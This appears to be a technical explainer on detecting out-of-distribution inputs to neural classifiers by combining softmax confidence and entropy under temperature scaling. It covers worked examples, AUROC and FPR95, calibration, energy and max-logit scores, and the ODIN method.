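# Detecting anomalous inputs by combining softmax confidence and entropy under temperature scaling

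## Softmax confidence, entropy and temperature as anomaly scores

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the kind of data a classifier was trained on. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The classifier labels each selfie as some dish, and a detector should reject the selfie or pass it to a person before anyone relies on the label. Most classifiers rely on what Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that every input in use comes from the same distribution as the training data. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other are out-of-distribution (OOD). An "anomalous example" is any input that does not conform to the training distribution, whether it arrived by accident or an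 attacker designed it.

The detectors that need the least computation use no second model. They compute one number from the classifier's output probabilities, usually the largest probability or the entropy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues, 2018) combines the two into a single score, after dividing the classifier's raw outputs by a constant called the temperature.

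### Why a classifier always returns a class

A neural network that sorts inputs into K classes ends in K raw numbers, one per class, called logits. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to zₖ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier predicts the class with the largest pᵢ. The probabilities sum to 1 over the K classes, so no probability is left for "none of these". If the input is a selfie, the classifier still returns the dish with the largest logit.

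The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which might have helped to detect anomalies. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels in the fraction. Logits of 8, 2, 1 and 1 therefore give the same output as logits of −2, −8, −9 and −9, although one might read the negative logits as weak support for every class.

A strange input often does not produce a flat output, with about the same probability for every class. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute this to the exponential function, which grows so fast that small differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. When they fed random noise to a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the average probability of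 the predicted digit was 91%.

A probability of 91% for noise is wrong if read as the chance of being right, but it can still be useful for detection, which only requires that real digits get higher values. The detector uses a score s(x), which should be higher for inputs that look in-distribution, and a threshold δ. It accepts x if s(x) > δ and flags it otherwise. Raising δ catches more anomalies but also rejects more ordinary inputs, and this tradeoff is unavoidable unless the score separates the two groups perfectly. The classifier itself is unchanged, and its label is kept for accepted inputs.

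### The two scores, with a temperature

Temperature enters before the softmax. Every logit is divided by the same positive constant T:

pᵢ(x; T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Softmax confidence, which many papers call maximum softmax probability or MSP, is the largest of these numbers:

S(x; T) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x; T)

Entropy takes in all of them:

H(x; T) = −Σᵢ pᵢ(x; T) log pᵢ(x; T)

Entropy H is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K (natural logarithm), when all K classes are equally likely. High entropy indicates uncertainty, so a detector uses −H as its score to keep the convention that inputs with higher scores look more in-distribution.

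With two classes, confidence and entropy carry the same information, because the larger probability determines the smaller one. With three or more classes, they can rank inputs differently. For example, the four-class outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.167, 0.167, 0.167) both have a confidence of 0.5, but the first has an entropy of 0.69 and the second has an entropy of 1.24. A detector based on confidence scores the two inputs equally, while one based on entropy scores the second as more anomalous. Which behaviour is better depends on how anomalous inputs affect the logits.

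An early result hints that softmax confidence and entropy may often disagree only slightly. Hendrycks and Gimpel mention in a footnote that they also tried scoring inputs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the softmax output from the uniform distribution, and that the results were highly correlated with those of softmax confidence. For a fixed number of classes K, this divergence equals log K − H, where H is the entropy, so it ranks inputs exactly as negative entropy does. The footnote gives no figures, though, and one score could still be slightly better on every task even if their results are highly correlated across tasks. The footnote also covers only the ordinary softmax, with T = 1.

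What T does to a single output is well understood. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe the limits: as T grows without bound the confidence approaches 1/K, and as T approaches 0 it approaches 1. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so the predicted class never changes. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give a short proof that entropy moves steadily between the extremes. Writing β for 1/T, they show that

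dH/dβ = −β Var(z)

where Var(z) is the variance of the logits when one draws a class at random from the tempered probabilities. A variance is never negative, so entropy can only fall as β rises, which means that it can only rise with T. It stays constant only when all the logits are equal.

The table applies the formulas to two invented inputs, one with a clear favourite and one without.

| Logits | T | Softmax output | Confidence S | Entropy H |
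|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.996, 0.002, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.996 | 0.0318 |
| 8, 2, 1, 1 | 10 | 0.393, 0.216, 0.195, 0.195 | 0.393 | 1.3360 |
| 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 1 | 0.387, 0.235, 0.235, 0.143 | 0.387 | 1.3257 |
| 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 10 | 0.263, 0.250, 0.250, 0.238 | 0.263 | 1.3857 |

For the top row, subtracting 8 from every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged and gives exponentials of 1, 0.0025, 0.0009 and 0.0009. These sum to 1.0043, so the top class has probability 1/1.0043 = 0.996. At T = 10, the gaps between the largest logit and the others shrink from 6 and 7 to 0.6 and 0.7, the exponentials become 1, 0.549, 0.497 and 0.497, and the top class's probability drops to 0.393.

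That value is almost the same as the flat input's confidence at T = 1, so a threshold chosen at one temperature cannot be used at another. The input with the clear favourite still has higher confidence and lower entropy at both temperatures, even though the flat input's entropy at T = 10 is within 0.001 of 1.3863, the maximum for four classes.

### Grading a detector with ten scores

Suppose a detector gives these scores to five ID inputs and five OOD inputs:

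- ID: 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.60
- OOD: 0.95, 0.72, 0.55, 0.41, 0.35

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The five ID and five OOD inputs form 25 pairs. The ID inputs at 0.99 and 0.97 score higher than all five OOD inputs, those at 0.93 and 0.88 score higher than four, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than three. The ID input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 84%. Random scoring would give 50% on average, and perfect separation would give 100%. The name comes from an equivalent definition, the area under the curve that plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves from high to low.

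FPR95 (false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) corresponds to one point on that curve. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, the detector has to accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold is just below 0.60. The detector then also accepts the OOD inputs at 0.95 and 0.72, which makes FPR95 40%. Lower is better. The name can confuse newcomers because "positive" in this literature usually means in-distribution. A false positive is therefore an anomaly that the detector accepts, whereas a doctor or a security engineer would expect the term to mean a false alarm.

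AUROC and FPR95 can change by quite different amounts because AUROC averages over all pairs of ID and OOD inputs, while FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID inputs. If the lowest-scoring ID input had scored 0.80 instead of 0.60, it would have outscored one more OOD input. AUROC would have risen only from 84% to 88%, but FPR95 would have halved from 40% to 20%.

Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring all ten scores or taking their logarithms leaves all 25 comparisons unchanged. The 95% threshold moves, but the same inputs pass it. In the four-class table, the gap in confidence between the two inputs falls from 0.61 at T = 1 to 0.13 at T = 10, but this alone doesn't show whether detection improves or worsens. Temperature can help or harm a detector only by changing how inputs are ranked. It can change the ranking because it acts on the logits before the softmax,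 so an input's new score depends on all its logits, not on its old score alone.

The absolute level of confidence on anomalous inputs matters little for detecting them. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, a digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on noise, but softmax confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%. A part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* text had a similar average confidence of 93% on weblogs, but the AUROC for separating the two sources was only 61% because weblog prose closely resembles newswire.

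AUROC and FPR95 do not account for how rare anomalies are, which a practitioner needs to know. If ten of 10,000 inputs are anomalous, a detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs flags about 500 ordinary ones, so even if it catches all ten anomalies, roughly 98% of its alarms are false. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size, and they also report the area under the precision–recall curve. Most later comparisons of softmax scores nonetheless lead with AUROC and FPR95.

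### Calibration and detection want different temperatures

Temperature scaling became popular for a purpose other than finding anomalies. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues state the condition as

P(predicted class is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

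and they found that modern networks miss it, mostly by being too confident. To measure the miss they sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, the average gap was 16.53%. After temperature scaling it was 1.26%. The method did not help everywhere. On a collection of Reuters news stories the gap started at 0.85% and ended at 0.91%, though a classifier that well calibrated had little to gain.

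Guo and colleagues hold back labelled examples from the same distribution as the training data and choose the T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels, which is the same as minimizing the average −log p of the correct class. Mattei and Loureiro show that this average is a convex function of β = 1/T, with a single minimum as long as the classifier gets at least one held-back example wrong. If it gets them all right, which can happen by chance with a small calibration set, the loss keeps falling as T goes to 0, because more confidence always improves the fit.

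Fitting the temperature cannot use OOD inputs, because an image from outside all K classes has no correct label whose probability could be raised. The fitted temperature reflects how overconfident the classifier is on familiar data, and there is no particular reason why it should also put unfamiliar data at the bottom of the ranking.

Choosing T for detection means optimising the ranking of inputs directly. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced the detector ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN makes a small change to each input before scoring it, and they tuned the size of this change together with T, trying ten temperatures between 1 and 1,000. They held out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and chose the setting with the lowest FPR95 on those images, without considering the accuracy of the probabilities.

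Confidences computed at a high temperature can look absurd as probabilities. At T = 1,000, the two inputs in the four-class table have confidences of 0.2513 and 0.2501. The first input has a clear favourite class, so 0.2513 is useless as an estimate of how likely the classifier is to be right, but it still ranks that input first. Yang and colleagues also distinguish these uses, writing that calibration employs a "much milder" temperature and that the ODIN score may no longer be meaningful as predictive confidence. A practitioner who wants both trustworthy probabilities and a detector may well need to run the softmax twice on the same logits, with two values of T.

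### The combined score in the 2020 survey

*Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020), published in *IEEE Access* as *Anomalous Example Detection in Deep Learning* (2020), surveys the wider set of detectors to which these scores belong. It divides anomalies by origin into unintentional ones, which exist independently of the classifier, as the selfie does, and intentional ones, or adversarial examples, which an attacker has altered to make a particular model err. Among unintentional anomalies, it separates novel examples, which an operator would typically add to the data the model treats as normal, from OOD examples, which an operator would usually discard. In practice, the survey uses the two terms interchangeably because methods for one often work for the other.

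Within each kind of anomaly the survey groups detectors by the labels that they require:

- Supervised detectors learn from examples marked as normal or anomalous. One of them measures how far an input lies from each class in several layers of the network, and uses labelled examples of both kinds to weight the layers.
- Semi-supervised detectors use labelled normal data plus an unlabelled mixture that may contain anomalies. The survey found no detector of this type for adversarial examples.
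- Unsupervised detectors use in-distribution data only. Here the survey places both the softmax-confidence baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel and ODIN.

Bulusu and colleagues class ODIN as unsupervised, but it fits that group imperfectly because Liang and colleagues tuned it on held-out OOD images. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of OOD images seemed unimportant, which only partly answers the objection. Bulusu and colleagues also note that OOD validation examples, where available, can improve an unsupervised method's threshold.

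According to the survey, supervised detectors usually perform best but can overfit to the anomalies they have seen, while unsupervised detectors apply more widely but are more sensitive to noise and corrupted data. The survey describes uncertainty-based methods, such as those using entropy, as easy to implement but only as good as their uncertainty estimates. It also describes a benchmark study in which calibration error grew as the test data moved away from the training data, and calibration after training was inadequate for detecting OOD examples. This is further evidence that a temperature fitted for calibration should be tested before it is used for detection.

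The survey contains very little about the combined score. It mainly covers post-hoc detection, in which a detector works on top of an already trained classifier. The ensemble of Vyas and colleagues requires training several classifiers with a special loss function, so the survey puts it under miscellaneous techniques, outside the three groups. The short description there is mostly about the training. It reports that the detection score combines the softmax score with entropy under temperature scaling, and that this score is high for ID examples and low for OOD examples, but it gives neither the temperature nor the rule for combining the two. The survey doesn't compare the combined score with confidence alone or entropy alone, and it discusses strengths and weaknesses only for whole families of methods. Readers need to consult the original experiments for the size of any gain and whether it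 comes from combining the scores or from the ensemble.

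## How temperature changes which inputs look anomalous

Raising the temperature flattens some softmax outputs faster than others, which can change how the scores rank inputs and therefore change AUROC and FPR95. For example, one input may look more anomalous than another at T = 1 but less anomalous at T = 10. The ranking depends on different features of the logits at high and low temperatures. Temperature also affects how much entropy contributes to a score that combines entropy with confidence.

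### What temperature does to one input

Dabah and Tirer (2024) proved that entropy rises with T in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, before Mattei and Loureiro gave their shorter proof. They also proved the stronger result that raising T lowers the sum of the L largest probabilities for every L below the number of classes, K. When L = 1, this sum is the confidence, so confidence falls as T rises. For the logits (6, 5, 0, 0), the sums for L = 1 to 4 are 0.728, 0.996, 0.998 and 1 at T = 1, and 0.333, 0.634, 0.817 and 1 at T = 10.

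Mattei and Loureiro note that this is an instance of majorisation, a strict way of comparing how spread out two distributions are, and trace the result to a 1965 paper on the condition numbers of matrices. If one distribution's running totals are at least as large as another's at every step, its Shannon entropy is no higher than the other's. The same holds for Rényi entropies, a family of alternative measures, so using one of them instead would not change the direction in which temperature moves the score.

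Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, and Mattei and Loureiro prove a converse. If multiplying the logits by a matrix and adding a constant vector preserves the predicted class for all possible logits, then the new logits equal the old ones times a positive number β, plus an amount that is the same for every class. The softmax cancels this shared amount, so its output is the same as that of temperature scaling with T = 1/β. A more flexible adjustment that preserves every label must therefore be nonlinear.

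Their other 2026 characterisation is geometric. Of all distributions over the K classes with a given target entropy, the one closest to the original output, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original, is the original output at some temperature. The theorem requires a single largest probability and no probabilities of zero. For example, the output (0.01, 0.09, 0.9) reaches an entropy of 0.9 at β ≈ 0.37, or T ≈ 2.7, and no other distribution with that entropy is closer to the original. In this sense, temperature scaling is an information projection, which distorts an output as little as the target entropy allows.

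All these theorems concern one input at a time. A detector applies the same T to every input, and the resulting entropy depends on each input's logits.

### Two inputs that change places

A four-class classifier might produce logits (6, 5, 0, 0) for input A and (4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) for input B. Input A could be a photograph of a dog, if two of the classes are similar breeds. For input B, the classifier moderately favours one class, and the other three are tied.

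At T = 1, subtracting the largest logit and exponentiating gives 1, 0.368, 0.0025 and 0.0025 for A, which sum to 1.373, so A's confidence is 1/1.373 = 0.728. For B the exponentials are 1 and three times 0.082, the sum is 1.246, and the confidence is 0.802. The same calculation at other temperatures gives this table:

| T | Confidence of A | Confidence of B | Entropy of A | Entropy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
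| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.980 | 0.365 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.607 | 0.714 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.538 | 0.887 | 1.198 |
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 1.349 | 1.380 |
| 1,000 | 0.2508 | 0.2505 | 1.386291 | 1.386294 |

At T = 0.5, B looks more in-distribution by both scores. At T = 1, the scores disagree because B has higher confidence but A has lower entropy. From T = 2 upwards, A looks more in-distribution by both. The two inputs' entropies cross at about T = 0.86, and their confidences cross at about T = 1.45. The labels stay the same at every temperature, and each column of the table changes steadily in the expected direction.

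Majorisation explains why the scores can disagree at T = 1. One output majorises another, and so is more concentrated, if its running totals are at least as high at every step when the probabilities are added from largest to smallest. At T = 1, B's largest probability is bigger than A's, but A's two largest total 0.996 and B's total 0.868, so neither output majorises the other. At T = 10, A's running totals are higher than B's (0.333 to 0.300, 0.634 to 0.533, 0.817 to 0.767), so confidence, entropy and all the Rényi entropies must agree that A is more concentrated.

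Whether the swap helps a detector depends on which input is the anomaly. If A is an ordinary photograph and B is noise, raising T corrects an error in the softmax confidence ranking at T = 1, but if A is the anomaly, raising T introduces an error. The algebra can't determine which case applies because it includes no information about where anomalous inputs come from.

Experiments by Dabah and Tirer on a different problem, conformal prediction, show that temperature also reorders the outputs of real networks. Conformal prediction gives each input a set of candidate labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, in this case 90%. It scores every pairing of an input with a label and includes the label in the set if the score is no higher than a cutoff. The cutoff is a quantile of the scores of held-back labelled examples, so a change that keeps all scores in the same order does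 not change any of the sets.

One version of the method, adaptive prediction sets, uses the running totals described above as scores. With a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, raising T from 1 to 1.524, the value fitted for calibration, increased the average set size from 5.31 labels to 9.14. About a third of the images received larger sets, about half kept the same size, and a small minority received smaller ones. Temperature cannot reorder the labels within one image, so the ranking of scores across images must have changed. A simpler version, which scores each label by its own probability, had an average set size of 1.62 labels before the temperature change and 1.57 after. All the images were in-distribution, so the experiment does not show whether the reordering would help detect anomalies.

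Dabah and Tirer's fitted temperatures ranged from 1.02 to 1.80 across the six combinations of network and dataset they tested. In the example of A and B, confidence and entropy disagree at some temperatures in this range and agree at others. Detectors such as ODIN often use temperatures hundreds of times higher, where the ranking follows simpler rules.

### The ranking at high temperature

When T is large compared with the differences between the logits, both scores have simple approximations. For a small number u, exp(u) is close to 1 + u. Writing z̄ for the mean of the K logits and z_max for the largest, the softmax formula gives

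S ≈ (1 + z_max/T) / (K + K z̄/T) ≈ 1/K + (z_max − z̄)/(KT)

For entropy, one can start from the slope dH/dβ = −β Var(z). When β is near 0, all classes have nearly the same probability, so Var(z) is nearly the ordinary variance of the K logits and hardly depends on β. Entropy is log K at β = 0, and adding up the slope from there gives

H ≈ log K − Var(z)/(2T²)

The terms 1/K and log K and the factors KT and 2T² are the same for every input, so at high temperature confidence ranks inputs by how far the largest logit lies above the mean, and entropy ranks them by the variance of the logits. The largest logit is 3.25 above the mean for A and 1.875 above it for B, and the variances are 7.69 and 1.17. A therefore looks more in-distribution by both measures, as the table shows. At T = 10 the approximations are within 0.003 of the exact values.

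Confidence and entropy can rank inputs differently even in the high-temperature limit. The logits (3, 0, 0, 0) have a maximum 2.25 above their mean and a variance of 1.69. For (2.1, 1.9, −2, −2), the maximum is 2.1 above the mean and the variance is 4.0. At all sufficiently high temperatures, the first input has higher confidence, but the second has lower entropy.

Liang and colleagues carried the expansion of confidence one step further to explain why high temperatures helped ODIN. They define U₁ as the average gap between the largest logit and each of the others, and U₂ as the average of the squared gaps. To this order, confidence ranks inputs by

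U₁ − U₂/(2T)

In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, U₁ tended to be larger for in-distribution images than for the OOD images tested. Among images with similar U₁, the in-distribution ones also tended to have larger U₂. For example, a dog picture produced a "cat" logit close to its "dog" logit and much lower logits for vehicles. An OOD image also had one large logit, but its other logits were close to one another.

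The larger U₁ raises the confidence of in-distribution images relative to OOD ones, but the larger U₂ lowers it. Raising T shrinks the U₂ term, so U₁ dominates. Once U₂/(2T) is negligible, raising T further brings little further benefit. Liang and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off above about T = 100 and proved that the detection error converges to a constant as T grows.

This account predicts the direction of the effect better than the temperature at which it occurs. For A and B, the expression with U₁ and U₂ puts the swap in confidence at T = 4.9, but the exact formula puts it at T = 1.45. The logit gaps in A go up to 6, so the terms that the expansion omits are not small at such temperatures.

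U₂ has the opposite effect on entropy. Written in terms of the gaps, the variance is

Var(z) = ((K − 1)/K) U₂ − ((K − 1)/K)² U₁²

If two images have the same U₁, the one with the larger U₂ has the larger variance and therefore the lower entropy at high temperature. If in-distribution images generally have the larger U₂, as they did on CIFAR-10, entropy could separate some images that confidence at high temperature cannot, so combining the scores might improve detection. This is an inference from the formulas. Liang and colleagues measured U₁ and U₂ but did not use them to test entropy.

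### Low temperatures and two-class problems

Temperatures below 1 have the opposite tendency: they exaggerate the differences between logits, until only the two largest matter. Let gᵢ be the gap between the largest logit and the logit of class i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest exponential gives

S = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gᵢ/T)), where the sum covers every class except the predicted one

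As T approaches 0, each exponential shrinks towards 0, but the one with the smallest gap shrinks most slowly and eventually makes up nearly the whole sum. Entropy behaves the same way because at low temperature it is close to the sum of exp(−gᵢ/T)(1 + gᵢ/T). Both scores therefore rank inputs by the gap between the two largest logits, and the remaining logits matter only when two inputs have the same gap. The gap is 1 for A and 2.5 for B, so B ranks higher by both scores at T = 0.5. This limit and the two-class result below are derived from the softmax formula rather than taken from the papers discussed here.

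In practice, very low temperatures also cause ties. At T = 0.1, B's confidence is only about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ below 1, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The same happens to every other input whose top two logits are well separated.

With only two classes there is a single gap, g, and the formula reduces to

S = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

In a single two-class network, such as a spam filter, confidence increases with the gap g between the two logits at every temperature. Entropy falls as confidence rises, so confidence minus entropy also increases with g. All three scores therefore rank inputs from most to least anomalous in the same order at any temperature from T = 1 to T = 1,000. Apart from rounding, neither changing the temperature nor combining the scores can change the network's AUROC or FPR95.

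The result does not extend to several networks whose outputs are averaged. Suppose two networks agree on the predicted class, with gaps of 10 and 0 for one input and gaps of 2 and 2 for another. At T = 1 the second input has the higher average confidence (0.88 versus 0.75), but at T = 10 the first does (0.62 versus 0.55). Changing the temperature can therefore improve or worsen detection for an ensemble of two-class networks, even though it cannot do so for any member alone.

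### How temperature weights a sum of the scores

The simplest way to combine the two scores is to subtract entropy from confidence. Their relative weights depend on the temperature, even though neither term has a coefficient, because differences in entropy and confidence shrink at different rates as the temperature rises. The derivation below is based on the formulas above and is not a published result.

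At T = 1, entropy tends to dominate. It can vary between 0 and log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand, whereas confidence can vary by at most 1. The imbalance is large even for confident predictions. In a ten-class problem, if the top class's probability falls from 1 to 0.99 and the other nine classes share the difference equally, confidence falls by 0.01 but entropy rises by 0.078, nearly eight times as much.

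At T = 1, confidence and entropy rank A and B in opposite orders. The confidence term adds 0.074 more to B's score than to A's, while the entropy term adds 0.108 more to A's than to B's. Because the entropy difference is larger, the combined score ranks A (0.122) above B (0.088), as entropy alone does.

At high temperature the balance reverses. Let Δgap be the difference between two inputs in the distance from the largest logit to the mean, and ΔVar the difference in the variance of their logits. The difference between their combined scores is then approximately

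Δgap/(KT) + ΔVar/(2T²)

The first term comes from confidence and the second from entropy. Doubling T halves the first but quarters the second. When Δgap and ΔVar are both positive, the two terms are equal at

T* = K ΔVar / (2 Δgap)

For A and B, ΔVar is 6.52, Δgap is 1.375 and K is 4, so T* is about 9.5 (the exact formulas give a balance point of about 9.3). At T = 10, entropy still supplies 48% of the difference between A and B. At T = 1,000, it supplies only about 1%, with entropy contributing 0.0000033 and confidence 0.00034.

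Even when entropy contributes only a small share of the score, it can decide the order of two inputs that are almost tied on confidence. It can't change the order of any other pairs, and AUROC is the fraction of normal–anomalous pairs ranked correctly. At T = 1,000, a four-class detector with logits of this size would therefore probably have nearly the same AUROC with or without entropy.

T* is also proportional to the number of classes, K. If Δgap and ΔVar stayed as they are for A and B, confidence and entropy would contribute equally at about T = 24 for ten classes, 237 for a hundred and 2,370 for a thousand. At T = 1,000, entropy's share of the score difference would then be about 2%, 19% and 70%, respectively. These percentages only illustrate the effect of K, because real classifiers with more classes also have different gaps and variances. Still, the same combined score at the same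 temperature can depend mostly on confidence on one benchmark and mostly on entropy on another.

Even the choice of logarithm affects the weights. Computing entropy in bits (base 2) multiplies it by 1.44 and raises T* by the same factor. This could change how the sum of entropy and confidence ranks inputs, although it would not change the ranking by either one alone.

To judge whether combining scores helps, readers of experiments such as those on the 2018 ensemble can compare the sum with each of its parts at the same temperature. If the sum at T = 1,000 beats confidence at T = 1, the gain may come from the temperature alone.

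### What every softmax score discards

The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and no temperature restores it. If the logits of two inputs differ only by a constant, they still differ only by a constant after being divided by T. The two inputs therefore have the same confidence and the same entropy at every temperature, so any sum of confidence and entropy is also the same for both.

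Mattei and Loureiro show that raising each probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and dividing by the total gives the same result as dividing the logits by T before applying softmax. A user who receives only a classifier's probabilities can therefore compute confidence or entropy at any temperature, if the probabilities are reported to enough decimal places. The scores in the rest of this section require the logits.

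The simplest score that keeps the constant is the max-logit score, z_max. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* for classifiers with hundreds or thousands of classes, many of which look alike. Such a classifier may give an ordinary image low confidence because it divides the probability among similar classes, as happens to A, but the image's largest logit can still be high. A's max-logit score is 6 and B's is 4, so A ranks higher without adjusting the temperature.

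Switching from softmax confidence to max-logit made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct. Average AUROC went from 90.08% to 90.22%. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, the average rose from 76.0% to 85.8%, but much of that gain came from one set of artificial blob images, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On scenes from classes outside the 365, which were the closest in the test to realistic anomalies, it rose only from 61% to 64%. Max-logit did worse than softmax confidence when the in-distribution data came from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, and the anomalies were images whose pixel values were randomly 1 or −1. AUROC then dropped from 89% to 79%.

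The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

E(x; T) = −T log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ/T)

Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the detector uses −E as its score. Adding a constant to every logit raises −E by that constant. At T = 1, −E is 8.004 for the logits (8, 2, 1, 1) and −1.996 for (−2, −8, −9, −9), although the softmax outputs are identical.

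Taking the logarithm of softmax confidence at T = 1 shows how the three scores are related:

log S = z_max − (−E)

Confidence is thus, in effect, the max-logit score minus the energy score. Liu and colleagues observe that both scores tend to be higher for in-distribution inputs, so subtracting them cancels some of the evidence. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number. The energy scores (−E) for the same two images were 11.19 and 7.11.

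Across six OOD datasets, replacing confidence with energy lowered this network's average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the datasets, textures and house numbers. Energy was therefore much better at the threshold used for FPR95, but not consistently better at ranking inputs.

The usual training loss, −log p of the correct class, depends only on the softmax output, so it does not directly push the overall level of the logits up or down. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that energy suits detection because training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. Training may still affect the level indirectly, because all inputs share the same weights, and the house number example suggests that it sometimes does. But the level is not guaranteed to be informative in another network.

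Temperature also affects these scores differently. Dividing every logit by T divides z_max by T and leaves the max-logit ranking unchanged. The energy ranking does change. As T approaches 0, −E approaches z_max, and at high temperature

−E ≈ T log K + z̄ + Var(z)/(2T)

As T rises, the variance term fades, and T log K is the same for all inputs, so energy ends up ranking inputs by their mean logit. This would explain why Liu and colleagues found that detection got worse as they raised T from 1 towards 1,000, and why they recommend leaving it at 1. The mean logit seems to be a poor guide to anomalies. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried it on two multi-label image classifiers, its AUROCs were 48% and 56%, close to chance, compared with 91% and 90% for max-logit.

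The high-temperature formula only partly supports a common explanation of ODIN. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), follow-up work found that ODIN's temperature works by returning the softmax score to logit space, which led to max-logit and similar scores. However, confidence at high T ranks inputs by z_max − z̄, whereas max-logit ranks them by z_max alone. The two rankings coincide if all inputs have the same mean logit and can differ otherwise. For image–text models, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the means are often similar for ID and OOD inputs. Its LogitGap score uses the average gap between the largest logit and the others, with no softmax or temperature.

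## Softmax confidence with temperature: ODIN and its successors

The formulas show that temperature can change how inputs are ranked, but experiments are needed to test whether the new ranking separates anomalies better. The earliest experiments used softmax confidence alone. Hendrycks and Gimpel left the temperature at 1, while ODIN raises it to 1,000 and slightly alters each image before scoring it. Later detectors vary the temperature from input to input.

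### The baseline at T = 1

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector relies on the observation that a classifier tends to give higher confidence to inputs it labels correctly than to inputs it gets wrong or that come from another distribution. Confidence can therefore be used both to predict errors and to find out-of-distribution inputs. They tested this with existing datasets, for instance by training a network on CIFAR-10 and then mixing CIFAR-10's test images with images from another dataset. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with making evaluation easier, since earlier work on deep classifiers had often used proprietary or low-quality data.

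The results varied a good deal with the kind of anomaly:

| Classifier's training data | Anomalous inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Scenes from the SUN collection | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Scenes from the SUN collection | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Gaussian noise | 88% |
| MNIST digits | Letters in printed typefaces | 85% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | Product reviews | 95% |
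| 15 internet newsgroups | Five other newsgroups | 75% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Tweets | 80% |

The film-review classifier has only two classes, so its 95% would be the same at any temperature. Temperature could in principle raise or lower the figure for the other classifiers.

The reported results probably overstate how well the detector works, because the in-distribution group appears to exclude misclassified images. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe this group once as the whole test set and once as only the correctly classified part. The shares they list fit the second description. Against Gaussian noise, in-distribution images make up 49% of the CIFAR-10 test but only 43% of the CIFAR-100 test, where the classifier makes more errors. Excluding misclassified images makes the task easier because their confidence is low too. On CIFAR-100, average confidence was 66% for misclassified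 images and 56% for the SUN scenes.

### ODIN step by step

Liang and colleagues kept the trained classifier as it was and changed only the score. For an image x, ODIN (short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks") works as follows:

1. Run x through the network and compute the softmax confidence S(x; T) at a high temperature, normally 1,000.
2. Compute the gradient of log S(x; T) with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction and rate at which each pixel affects the confidence.
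3. Move every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the confidence.
4. Run the altered image x̃ through the network and accept the input as in-distribution if S(x̃; T) exceeds the threshold δ.

The formula for the third step is

x̃ = x − ε sign(−∇ₓ log S(x; T))

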